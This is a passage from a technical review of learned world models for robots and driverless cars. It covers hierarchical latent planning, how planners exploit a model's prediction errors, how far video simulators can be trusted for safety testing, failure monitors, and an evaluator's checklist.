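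Two comparisons show that the full gain requires both these distances and dividing the task in time. When Zhang, Terver and colleagues planned with only the bottom level but measured distances in a higher level's latent space, the success rate never exceeded 31%. When they kept all three planning levels but gave them a single shared latent space, the success rate was only a little over half of H-JEPA's.

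Extra levels don't help on every task. On the block-pushing task, a three-level model did badly, probably because the recordings were so short that it could use only 58% as many training examples as LeWorldModel.

H-JEPA has not yet controlled a physical robot. Its developers trained it on real robot recordings and compared its planned paths with those of the human operators. Plain latent prediction failed completely on these recordings because the encoder kept the background and discarded the arm. The background differed between recordings but stayed the same within each one, which made it easy to predict. The developers fixed this by also training the network to work out the action from two successive states.

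LeWorldModel and H-JEPA were trained on recordings with actions and no internet video. They are good evidence that planning in a learned latent space works, but unlike V-JEPA 2-AC, they can't show how much training a model on ordinary footage helps a robot.

### Models that output video and actions together

Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) tests the value of ordinary footage more directly by comparing pretraining on web video with pretraining on video of remotely operated robots. After fine-tuning, the robot placed objects 16.1 cm from the target on average with web video and 16.0 cm with robot video. This suggests that web video, which is far cheaper, can be just as useful for pretraining. However, 16 cm is a large error for a robot that has to put a pepper in a mug, and the results could also be similar because neither kind of pretraining helps much.

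Praxis-1 is a diffusion model with 27 billion parameters that predicts video and actions together. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 episodes of RoboLab-120, an NVIDIA benchmark. FLUX 3 Action scored 42.9%, the smallest Cosmos 3 model scored 36.8%, and π0.5, a policy built on a vision-language model, scored 28.0%. If every model ran the same number of episodes, Praxis-1's lead over FLUX is about 1.6 standard errors, while its lead over the other two is clear.

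These results show that video pretraining is useful for control, but they aren't evidence of planning in the sense used above. Praxis-1 outputs an action directly, as a policy does, and needn't compare the consequences of several actions. Its predicted video might guide its actions, or both might come from the same latent representation without one affecting the other. Researchers could test this by altering the predicted video during a task and checking whether the actions change.

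In other systems, the predicted video clearly guides the actions. *mimic-video* (2025) uses an internet-trained video model to predict how a task will unfold, and a second network derives the robot's movements from the latent representation of that prediction. 1X's *From Video to Action* describes a similar policy for the company's humanoid robot NEO. The robot follows one predicted future as its plan instead of choosing among many.

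### Does a better video make a better plan?

A closed-loop benchmark scores a video model by how often a robot using it completes a task. The robot acts on the predictions, sees what happened and predicts again, so a mistake affects everything that follows.

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether video models help robots plan in simulated tasks. A vision-language model or another policy proposes several plans, the video model generates what the robot would see under each, and a scoring step picks the best plan. The video models helped most when the robot had to move around. Success at identifying a partly hidden object rose from 50.3% without a video model to 64.8% with the best one, and success at finding the place shown in a photograph rose from 35.4% to 46.5%.

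With a robot arm, the best video model raised success from 44.5% to 46.5%, a difference that could easily be chance over 200 episodes. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that contact between objects is much harder to predict than a change of viewpoint. But with a weaker policy, the same video model raised success from 24.0% to 44.7%. Apparently a video model can help an arm avoid bad plans without improving on good ones, though some of the weaker policy's gain may come from the scoring step, which the policy alone didn't have.

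The models with the best-looking videos were not reliably the most useful. Success was more closely related to what the researchers call controllability. They measured this by how similar the predicted frames were to what the robot actually saw after acting, so it reflects accuracy as much as control.

Training on recordings with actions improved both controllability and success. Wan 2.1's success rate at identifying objects rose from 58.3% to 62.6%. But this training isn't always necessary. Runway's Gen-4, the model that scored 64.8%, didn't have it and received its instructions as text.

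Newer benchmarks also find that visual quality is a poor guide to how well a model works for robots. In *WorldArena* (2026), commercial generators such as Veo 3.1 had the highest visual scores, but models built for robots generally did better on measures of interaction. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) found that visual quality scores barely differed between models, while success at carrying out the generated actions varied widely. This mismatch is partly because the quality score is too insensitive to predict much.

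It is less clear whether physical accuracy predicts success. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), models also predicted what a robot's touch sensors would register. A robot plugging in an HDMI cable failed every time with Genie Envisioner and succeeded 70% of the time with Vidar, even though Genie Envisioner's touch predictions were more similar to the real readings on average. *WorldArena 2.0* suggests that success depends on a few details, such as the exact moment of contact, which an average can hide. But a third model, Wan 2.2, had both the best touch predictions and a 100% success rate, and three models are too few to establish a pattern.

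A robot can fail a task even when the generated video is correct. *RoboProbe* (2026) points out that many of these benchmarks use a separate program to turn the video into robot movements, and that errors in that program may cause the failure.

### Errors that add up

Errors carry over from one step of a rollout to the next, as the lamp experiments showed. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much worse a plan can be than the best available one. This limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps in the plan. Actual plans may do much better, since the limit describes the worst case.

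Longer plans are also harder to search for. If a robot has ten options at each step, it has 100 possible two-step plans and 10 billion possible ten-step plans.

Hierarchies reduce both problems by making each prediction cover more time. In *WARP-JEPA* (2026), a follow-up to H-JEPA, the bottom level predicts five simulator steps at a time and the third level predicts 20. To look 40 steps ahead, the bottom level makes eight predictions in a row and the third level makes two. Another partial remedy is to train on rollouts. V-JEPA 2-AC's training included two-step rollouts to teach the predictor to limit the errors it passed on.

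### Errors that the search finds

A longer search can also make a plan worse, even if the number of steps stays the same. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that are in fact equally good, and the model's score for each has a random error with standard deviation σ. The planner picks the plan with the best score, which is simply the one with the most flattering error. To find out how large that error typically is, let Φ(m) be the share of a bell curve that lies below m standard deviations. The chance that all 1,000 errors lie below m is Φ(m) multiplied by itself 1,000 times, and setting this to one half gives

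Φ(m)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.5

Φ(m) = 0.9993

m ≈ 3.2

So the model typically overrates the chosen plan by about 3.2σ. The overestimate is about 1.5σ with ten plans and about 4.8σ with a million.

The overrating does no harm in this example because every plan was equally good. If one plan were better than the rest by 2σ, the planner would pick it about 12% of the time, compared with 0.1% if it picked at random. As long as the errors are equally large for all plans, more search should help on average, or at least not hurt.

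Planning suffers when the model's errors are larger for some plans than for others. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 plans involve unusual movements, for which the errors are five times as large. The largest error in a plan's favor is typically around 7.5σ among those ten, compared with about 3.2σ among the others. The planner will therefore pick one of the ten about 95% of the time, although they make up only 1% of the plans. As *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out, the usual cost function does not keep the search close to the training data. The cross-entropy method makes this worse, because each round draws new plans around those that scored best in the previous round.

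Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect by running the current plan in a simulator after every round of search. They compare a bad plan that the model scores highly to an adversarial example, an input optimised to make a network misjudge it. In one of their tests, DINO-WM had to guide an agent through a door in a wall. Each round compared 300 plans. Success rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. The model predicted that the final plans would reach the goal, but in the simulator some ended on the wrong side of the wall.

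The wall task is an extreme case, partly because its training data is faulty. Tian and colleagues found that some recorded positions don't match the pictures, and the bad plans relied on the resulting errors.

They tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner, and measured the share of problems that a plan from some round solved but the final plan failed. The share was between 14% and 68% for seven combinations and at most 8% for the other six. This measure somewhat overstates the harm, because a planner whose success only fluctuates from round to round will also fail some problems it solved earlier. For LeWorldModel's cube task, the share was 16%, but overall success fell only from 68% to 64%.

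H-JEPA's planner, which adjusts its actions by gradient descent instead of random sampling, has a similar problem. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tracked this planner in 720 situations in the maze. The first ten adjustments reduced the robot's actual distance from its target, measured in latent space, from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 adjustments, that distance was 23.4, and the gap between the actual and predicted distances had grown from 8.6 to 16.7.

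They also tested how well the model ranks plans from different sources. They gave it eight plans at a time, carried out all eight from the same starting point, and checked whether the one it ranked highest did best. It was right 27% of the time for movements taken from the training recordings, but only 12% of the time for plans from a long search, about the same as guessing (12.5%). The searched plans may have been harder to rank because the model scored them all highly, but its score still didn't help to choose between them.

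### Keeping the search honest

The most obvious remedy is to forbid actions outside the range of the training data. This raised DINO-WM's success on the wall task from 39% to 52%, but slightly lowered LeWorldModel's success on two other tasks. On the cube task, only 3% of the actions were out of range to begin with, and the bad plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

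Detecting bad plans from the model's own predictions doesn't work well either. Tian and colleagues tried several scores for how unusual a predicted future looks, and none reliably separated failures from successes. This makes sense, since the search had selected those futures because they looked like the goal.

Their own remedy, the round-trip check, compares the predicted future with the planned actions. A small extra network estimates the total movement between two successive predicted states. If the planned actions add up to a long move to the right but the network estimates a short one, the planner penalizes that plan. This raised success at the wall from 39% to 76%, close to the 82% of a model fine-tuned on corrected data. On the cube task with replanning, the check raised success from 70% to 81%. It added at most 3.1% to the planning time and left the world model unchanged.

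Liu, Fang and colleagues instead shorten the search or drop it. They train a second network on recorded movements and the states those movements reached. This network proposes plans, and the world model only chooses among them. Picking the best of 100 proposals without further adjustment brought the robot closer to its target (20.2) than H-JEPA's search did after any number of steps they tested. *WARP-JEPA* also replaces the repeated search with a single round of proposals. A robot that plans this way may miss a good plan that resembles nothing in the recordings, and finding such plans is part of what a world model is supposed to make possible.

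Replanning limits the damage from a bad plan, since the robot carries out only the beginning before it looks again and makes a new plan. But *Stuck in Place* (2026) describes a case where replanning repeats a mistake. The model wrongly favours an action that leaves the robot where it is, and the planner starts each new search from its previous plan, so it arrives at the same action again. Starting from a random plan instead helps break the loop, as does a memory of the model's recent prediction errors.

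*Stuck in Place* also lists older remedies from reinforcement learning, including models that estimate their own uncertainty and retraining on the situations that the planner brings about. Retraining addresses the cause most directly, because it supplies data where the search found the model's errors, but the robot first has to carry out some of the bad plans. This does no damage in a simulator, where Tian, Liu and their colleagues ran their experiments and could restart from exactly the same state after each failure, but a physical robot may break a cup on its first attempt.

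## Can learned simulators be trusted for safety testing?

A robot breaking a cup during a test does little harm, but testing in the real world whether a robot will crush a hand or a car will stop for a child is too dangerous. Developers therefore run policies inside a learned simulator, an action-conditioned video model that replaces the real world.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind's robotics team, 2025) also gives a practical reason for using learned simulators. A conventional simulator needs a digital model of every object, and matching its images to the robot's camera footage can take months. Real trials are also slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work.

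### How a test runs

In planning, the video model helps to choose the actions. In testing, the policy chooses them, and the video model only supplies what the cameras would see:

1. The tester takes a real camera frame, or edits one to add a hazard.
2. The policy receives the frame and an instruction, and outputs its next movements.
3. The video model receives those movements and generates the next frames.
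4. The policy receives the generated frames and chooses again. This continues until the time is up.
5. A person or a vision-language model watches the video and scores the outcome.
6. To check the simulator, the testers run the same policy from the same starting point in reality and compare.

Some studies give the video model recorded actions instead of running the policy inside it. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the model received the recorded actions of six policies, each from the same 90 sessions. The policies' success rates in the generated videos had a correlation of 0.983 with their real ones. This is an easier test, because the policy never sees the generated frames and so can't react to mistakes in them. The test also can't replace real trials if the recorded actions come from those trials.

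### Gemini Robotics in a Veo simulator

Google DeepMind fine-tuned its video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to generate four camera views at once from a sequence of robot poses. The team then tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on a two-armed robot. The tests covered five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each rollout lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The whole project included more than 1,600 real trials.

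The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones.

The team also used an image editor to change the opening frames, then built the edited scenes on a real table. They changed the background, added a small or a large soft toy as a distraction, or had the robot handle an unfamiliar object. For the best policy, the simulator predicted that the toys would reduce success the least and the unfamiliar object the most, and the real trials confirmed this. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86. With only four kinds of change, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant, so the evidence is encouraging but weak.

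A language model helped select safety-test scenes in which the policy could recognise the hazard only by combining the picture with the request. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand next to the block. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The team recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

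So the simulator can find real dangers before anyone gets hurt. But the paper doesn't report how many predicted dangers were real or how many real dangers the simulator missed. A video that shows a danger is a good reason to run a careful test with props, but the test may still be needed when the video looks safe.

### Waymo's world model

Waymo (2026) describes a simulator for its driverless cars, built on Genie 3. The model generates camera images and lidar readings, which are distances measured with laser light. Engineers can change the car's route, the road layout, the other road users or the weather. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. The examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant.

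Waymo gives no figures on how closely the simulations match real driving, and there are hardly any real encounters with elephants on the road to compare them with. Such a test can show whether the driving software does something absurd in response to something unfamiliar, but not how often the car would hit an elephant.

Waymo also replays real drives with a counterfactual change, for instance to test whether a car that yielded could safely have gone ahead. The recording only shows what other drivers did when the car yielded, so the model has to predict what they would have done if it had gone ahead. If the model's training data mostly contains drivers who brake in time, it may make going ahead look safer than it would have been.

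Real roads also produce problems that nobody thought to simulate. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the cars had driven past ramp closure signs. We can learn little about the simulator's accuracy from the recall, because even a perfect simulator only reveals problems in the situations that engineers try.

### Ranking policies and estimating failure rates

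A safety evaluator wants to know how often a developer's chosen policy will fail, which is harder to determine than which of eight versions is best.

The Google DeepMind team measured ranking with the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, one looks for the policies that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, takes the largest real gap in success among them (or zero if there are none), and averages the results. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 50% of the time in reality, and 50%, 30% and 35% in the simulator. The simulator has swapped the last two, whose real gap is 10 points, so the score is

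(0 + 0.10 + 0.10) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.07

If the simulator had given 8%, 6% and 5% instead, the score (0) and the correlation (1) would both be perfect, even though every failure rate would be badly wrong.

Rankings of robot policies from a video model can agree very closely with rankings from real trials. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ran eight policies in a video model, starting from the opening frames of real trials in RoboArena, a benchmark that compares policies on physical robots. The results had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard. The 4,186 rollouts took 100 hours on one high-end graphics card.

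GPT-4o scored each rollout from 0 to 5 for progress. If a video model error made an object vanish, the policy kept the credit for its progress up to that point. This is fair to the policies and probably improves the ranking, but the score isn't a success rate.

*ProWorld* (2026) does compare success rates, for 12 pairs of policy and task. The correlation was 0.95, and the line that best fitted the results was

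simulated success = 0.82 × real success + 10.53

On this line, a policy that never succeeds appears to succeed 11% of the time. The line is also too flat at high success rates, the range that matters for safety decisions. A policy that fails 3% of the time is three times as unreliable as one that fails 1% of the time, but it would appear to fail only about a fifth more often (9.9% versus 8.3%).

Errors of this kind can also misrank the best policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested an adapted Wan 2.2 on eight policies, using a conventional simulator as the reference. The video model's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the simulator's. But the three best policies, which succeeded 79%, 82% and 85% of the time in the simulator, scored 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7% in the video model, so the best policy ranked last of the three. The paper's own model ranked all eight correctly and was never more than 7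 points off.

Simulators err in different directions, so there is no standard correction. Veo predicted success rates that were too low, while *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) both found that policies did better in the video model than in reality.

### How a physical error becomes a safety error

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second when a pedestrian steps out 16 metres ahead. The road is wet, so the brakes take 6 metres per second off the car's speed every second. The video model makes the car slow down by 8, as if the road were dry. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

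simulated: 15² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 14.1 metres

real: 15² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 18.8 metres

The simulated car stops about two metres short of the pedestrian, but the real one hits the pedestrian at nearly 6 metres per second. If the pedestrian had been 30 metres away, both cars would have stopped in time. Small physical errors matter mainly in close calls, so a simulator can match reality in nearly every trial and still miss most of the collisions.

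If a simulator shows only a third of the true collisions, a system with a 2% collision risk will have about 7 collisions in 1,000 simulated trials instead of 20, so its risk will look like 0.7%. A test with no collisions is also less reassuring than it would be with a perfect simulator. After 1,000 trials without a collision, we could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.3% if the simulator were perfect, but only that it was below about 0.9% with this one.

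A simulator can also show collisions that wouldn't happen. If p is the true collision rate, s the share of true collisions that the simulator shows, and f the share of safe trials that it turns into collisions, then

simulated collision rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) measured s and f for three research models, none of them Waymo's. The test for s used 100 dashcam videos of real crashes. Each model received the frame from half a second before the impact and the path the filming car took. Vista showed a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. In their other videos, the vehicles stopped getting closer, the filming car left its given path, or the other vehicle changed course or faded away. The third model, which the researchers had also trained on about 6,200 accident clips, showed a collision in 86% of cases.

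On 50 safe clips from the same dashcam collection, Vista showed a false collision in 2% and the accident-trained model in 8%. On ordinary city driving, no model's false-collision rate exceeded 1%.

We can put the dashcam figures into the formula for 1,000 trials with 20 true collisions:

Vista: 0.09 × 20 + 0.02 × 980 ≈ 2 + 20 = 22

accident-trained model: 0.86 × 20 + 0.08 × 980 ≈ 17 + 78 = 95

Vista predicts 22 collisions, close to the real total of 20, but only about 2 of the 22 are real. The other model predicts 95, nearly five times the real total, but a person who watched those 95 videos would find 17 of the 20 real collisions. The other model is therefore better for finding dangers, though neither can be relied on to measure how common they are. These figures are rough, since 2% of 50 clips is a single clip.

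False collisions matter more as real ones become rarer. If one trial in 10,000 ends in a real collision and the model falsely shows a collision in 1% of the safe trials, there will be about 100 false collisions for every real one. Video models that are accurate enough to rank policies may be far from accurate enough to estimate a collision rate this low.

### Models that expect success

The driving models miss collisions mainly because their training videos contain hardly any. Robot recordings also contain few failures, since operators mostly record successful demonstrations. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a real recording in which a robot failed to lift a milk carton. Given the same actions, Wan 2.2 generated a video of a successful lift, with no visible flaws.

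In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful action sequences and ran them in a conventional simulator to see which now failed. A model that predicts both the future and a success score rated about 80% of 484 such failures as likely successes. After training on other failures of this type, four copies of the model still rated 30% to 43% of the 484 as likely successes. In tests on a physical robot arm, the predicted ending looked more like a success than a failure for 90% of failures before similar training and 33% after.

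But a model can make fewer optimistic mistakes without being able to tell failures from successes. The retrained model also rated 38% of successes as failures, up from 31% before retraining. On another set of tasks, it rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but 99% of successes as failures.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports the most extreme case, in learned simulators that predict the state of a walking robot's body rather than video. The simulators were trained on recordings that contained no falls. Policies trained to walk in them fell there in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes, but fell in all 80 episodes under a proper physics simulation. Like the planners in the previous section, these policies had exploited the simulators' errors. A policy should therefore never be tested in the model it was trained in.

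*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether video models can show how and when a policy fails, by comparing seven models with a conventional simulator on tasks for two-armed robots. Policy success rates in the best model correlated with those in the simulator at 0.597, but the stages at which policies failed correlated at only 0.052. When the simulator runs were repeated, the correlations were 0.942 and 0.903, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain the model's lower correlations.

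The researchers also looked for small changes to a scene that make a policy much less reliable. Turning a bottle by 20° reduced one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four video models predicted that the rate would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 percentage points. Across 60 such changes and seven models, 95% of the predictions understated the size of the effect. Selecting changes with large effects explains part of this, because almost any error understates an effect that is close to the maximum. The errors still matter because safety testers are looking for these sudden failures.

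Contact is another weakness of learned simulators. Google DeepMind reports that its simulator has trouble with small objects and contact, and in one video a new object appeared as the gripper touched another. Video models can also miss most of an impact's effect, as happened with the rocking block in the pendulum study. Training on more physical information may help. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), a model of vision and touch had an average correlation of 0.602 with real trials, which rose to 0.885 after it also learned from the state of the scene.

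### Correcting the simulator with real trials

Testers can estimate a simulator's bias by running some of the same trials in reality. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use the formula

estimated real success = average over many simulated trials + average of (real − simulated) over the paired trials

Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 further trials, each run both in the simulator and in reality, it succeeds 94% of the time in the simulator and 86% in reality. Subtracting this 8-point difference from 95% gives an estimated real success rate of 87%. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid however bad the simulator is, although a bad simulator makes it wide.

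With a conventional physics simulator, Badithela and colleagues needed only 20 to 25% fewer real trials for the same precision. The method also doesn't solve the problem of rare events. If a policy fails 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 50 real trials will contain no failures, in which case the correction can't account for failures that the simulator misses.

Developers would like a cheaper check that needs no real trials. Ma and colleagues compared automatic video scores with human ratings of how well rollouts matched real outcomes. Scores for background stability correlated negatively with the human ratings (−0.45), because a video in which nothing moves gets a high score. A vision-language model's ratings of the physics had a correlation of −0.11. Picture-quality scores seemed to do much better, but the human ratings included extra points for videos that looked right, which explains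 some of the agreement.

### Surprise as an alarm

A video model can also monitor a robot while it works. The model predicts what should come next, and a program compares the prediction with what the cameras record. In the form used by *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), the program raises an alarm when

r(t) > λ

where r(t) is a score for how unusual the last few moments were, and λ is a threshold chosen from successful runs.

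Choosing λ is difficult, as the many false alarms in the falling-ball test showed. Even if only 1% of moments in successful runs exceed λ, a robot that checks once a second will raise about 36 false alarms an hour. A better method is to take the highest score from each of, say, 100 successful runs and set λ so that only five of these scores exceed it. About 5% of later successful runs should then cause an alarm, if conditions stay the same.

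The system in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only if the scene looks unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are very uncertain. It predicted 91% of failures, with fewer false alarms than a version that needed only one of these signs. But if one run in 100 fails and 5% of the good runs cause an alarm, 1,000 runs will produce about 9 correct alarms and 50 false ones. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that false alarms can also do harm, which could be serious if a surgical robot stops in the middle of a cut.

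A high surprise score justifies slowing down or asking a person to look, but it doesn't show that anything dangerous has happened, because a change of lighting can raise it too. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) uses surprise to reject faulty sensor readings in simulated driving, which protects the car from a broken camera. But a child running into the road is also surprising, and a filter must not discard the readings that show the child.

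A low surprise score is not evidence of safety. A gripper moving smoothly towards someone's hand may be predictable, and the better the model predicts the contact, the lower the score. To catch such failures, a monitor has to check what the model predicts as well as whether the prediction came true. *FARM* (2026) tries this by training a small network to detect signs of failure in the internal states of a frozen world model, much as a probe estimates speed.

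### What a prediction test says about planning

Evaluators may also want to use tests of physical prediction to judge what an agent could plan, such as whether it could carry out a dangerous physical task. A high score on telling possible videos from impossible ones is weak evidence of that ability, because an agent can recognise a wrong outcome without knowing how to bring about the right one.

A video model can help control a robot even if it scores poorly on a physics benchmark. For example, robots could pick up cups with V-JEPA 2 despite its poor score on IntPhys 2. An agent may also work by replanning after every step, running a conventional simulator, or using a policy that makes no predictions.

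Xu and colleagues found that a model's predictions can improve while its control gets worse. Retraining one model on altered grasps made its predictions more sensitive to bad actions, but its success at opening a drawer fell from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. The same network also chose the actions, so the retraining may have directly damaged its ability to choose them. Either way, an evaluator who relied on the prediction score would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model's control.

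The direct test is to let the agent attempt harmless tasks that need the same skills as harmful ones. If it succeeds, it has at least that much ability, but an agent that fails might still succeed with different tools, more time or different instructions.

### What an evaluator should ask for

Regulators have begun to require evidence about simulators. On 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure that virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. For a learned simulator, an evaluator should ask for at least the following:

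1. *Paired real trials.* The developer should report real and simulated failure rates for the same policy and starting points, with the number of trials and a confidence interval. A correlation alone isn't enough, and neither is agreement with another simulator.
2. *Known failures.* Give the simulator the moments before real accidents and failed grasps, and count how many it reproduces. Do the same with safe recordings to count false failures.
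3. *Close calls.* Change one thing at a time, such as a distance or an angle, until the real policy starts to fail, and check that the simulated policy fails at the same point.
4. *Failures in the training data.* Ask how many collisions, drops and falls the model learned from, and whether they resemble those in the test.
5. *Separation.* Nobody should have trained the policy in this simulator or used it to choose the policy.
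6. *Repeated rollouts.* Run each scene many times with different random seeds, because a generator may show only the most common outcome.
7. *Scoring rules.* Find out who or what judged the videos, how often the judge agreed with people, and how it counted rollouts in which objects vanished or appeared.
8. *Limits of use.* The developer should state the longest rollout and the kinds of contact, weather and objects for which real trials support the results, and repeat the checks whenever the video model changes.
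9. *Monitoring after release.* Compare the failures that occur in service with those the simulator predicted, and add the ones it missed to the next round of tests.
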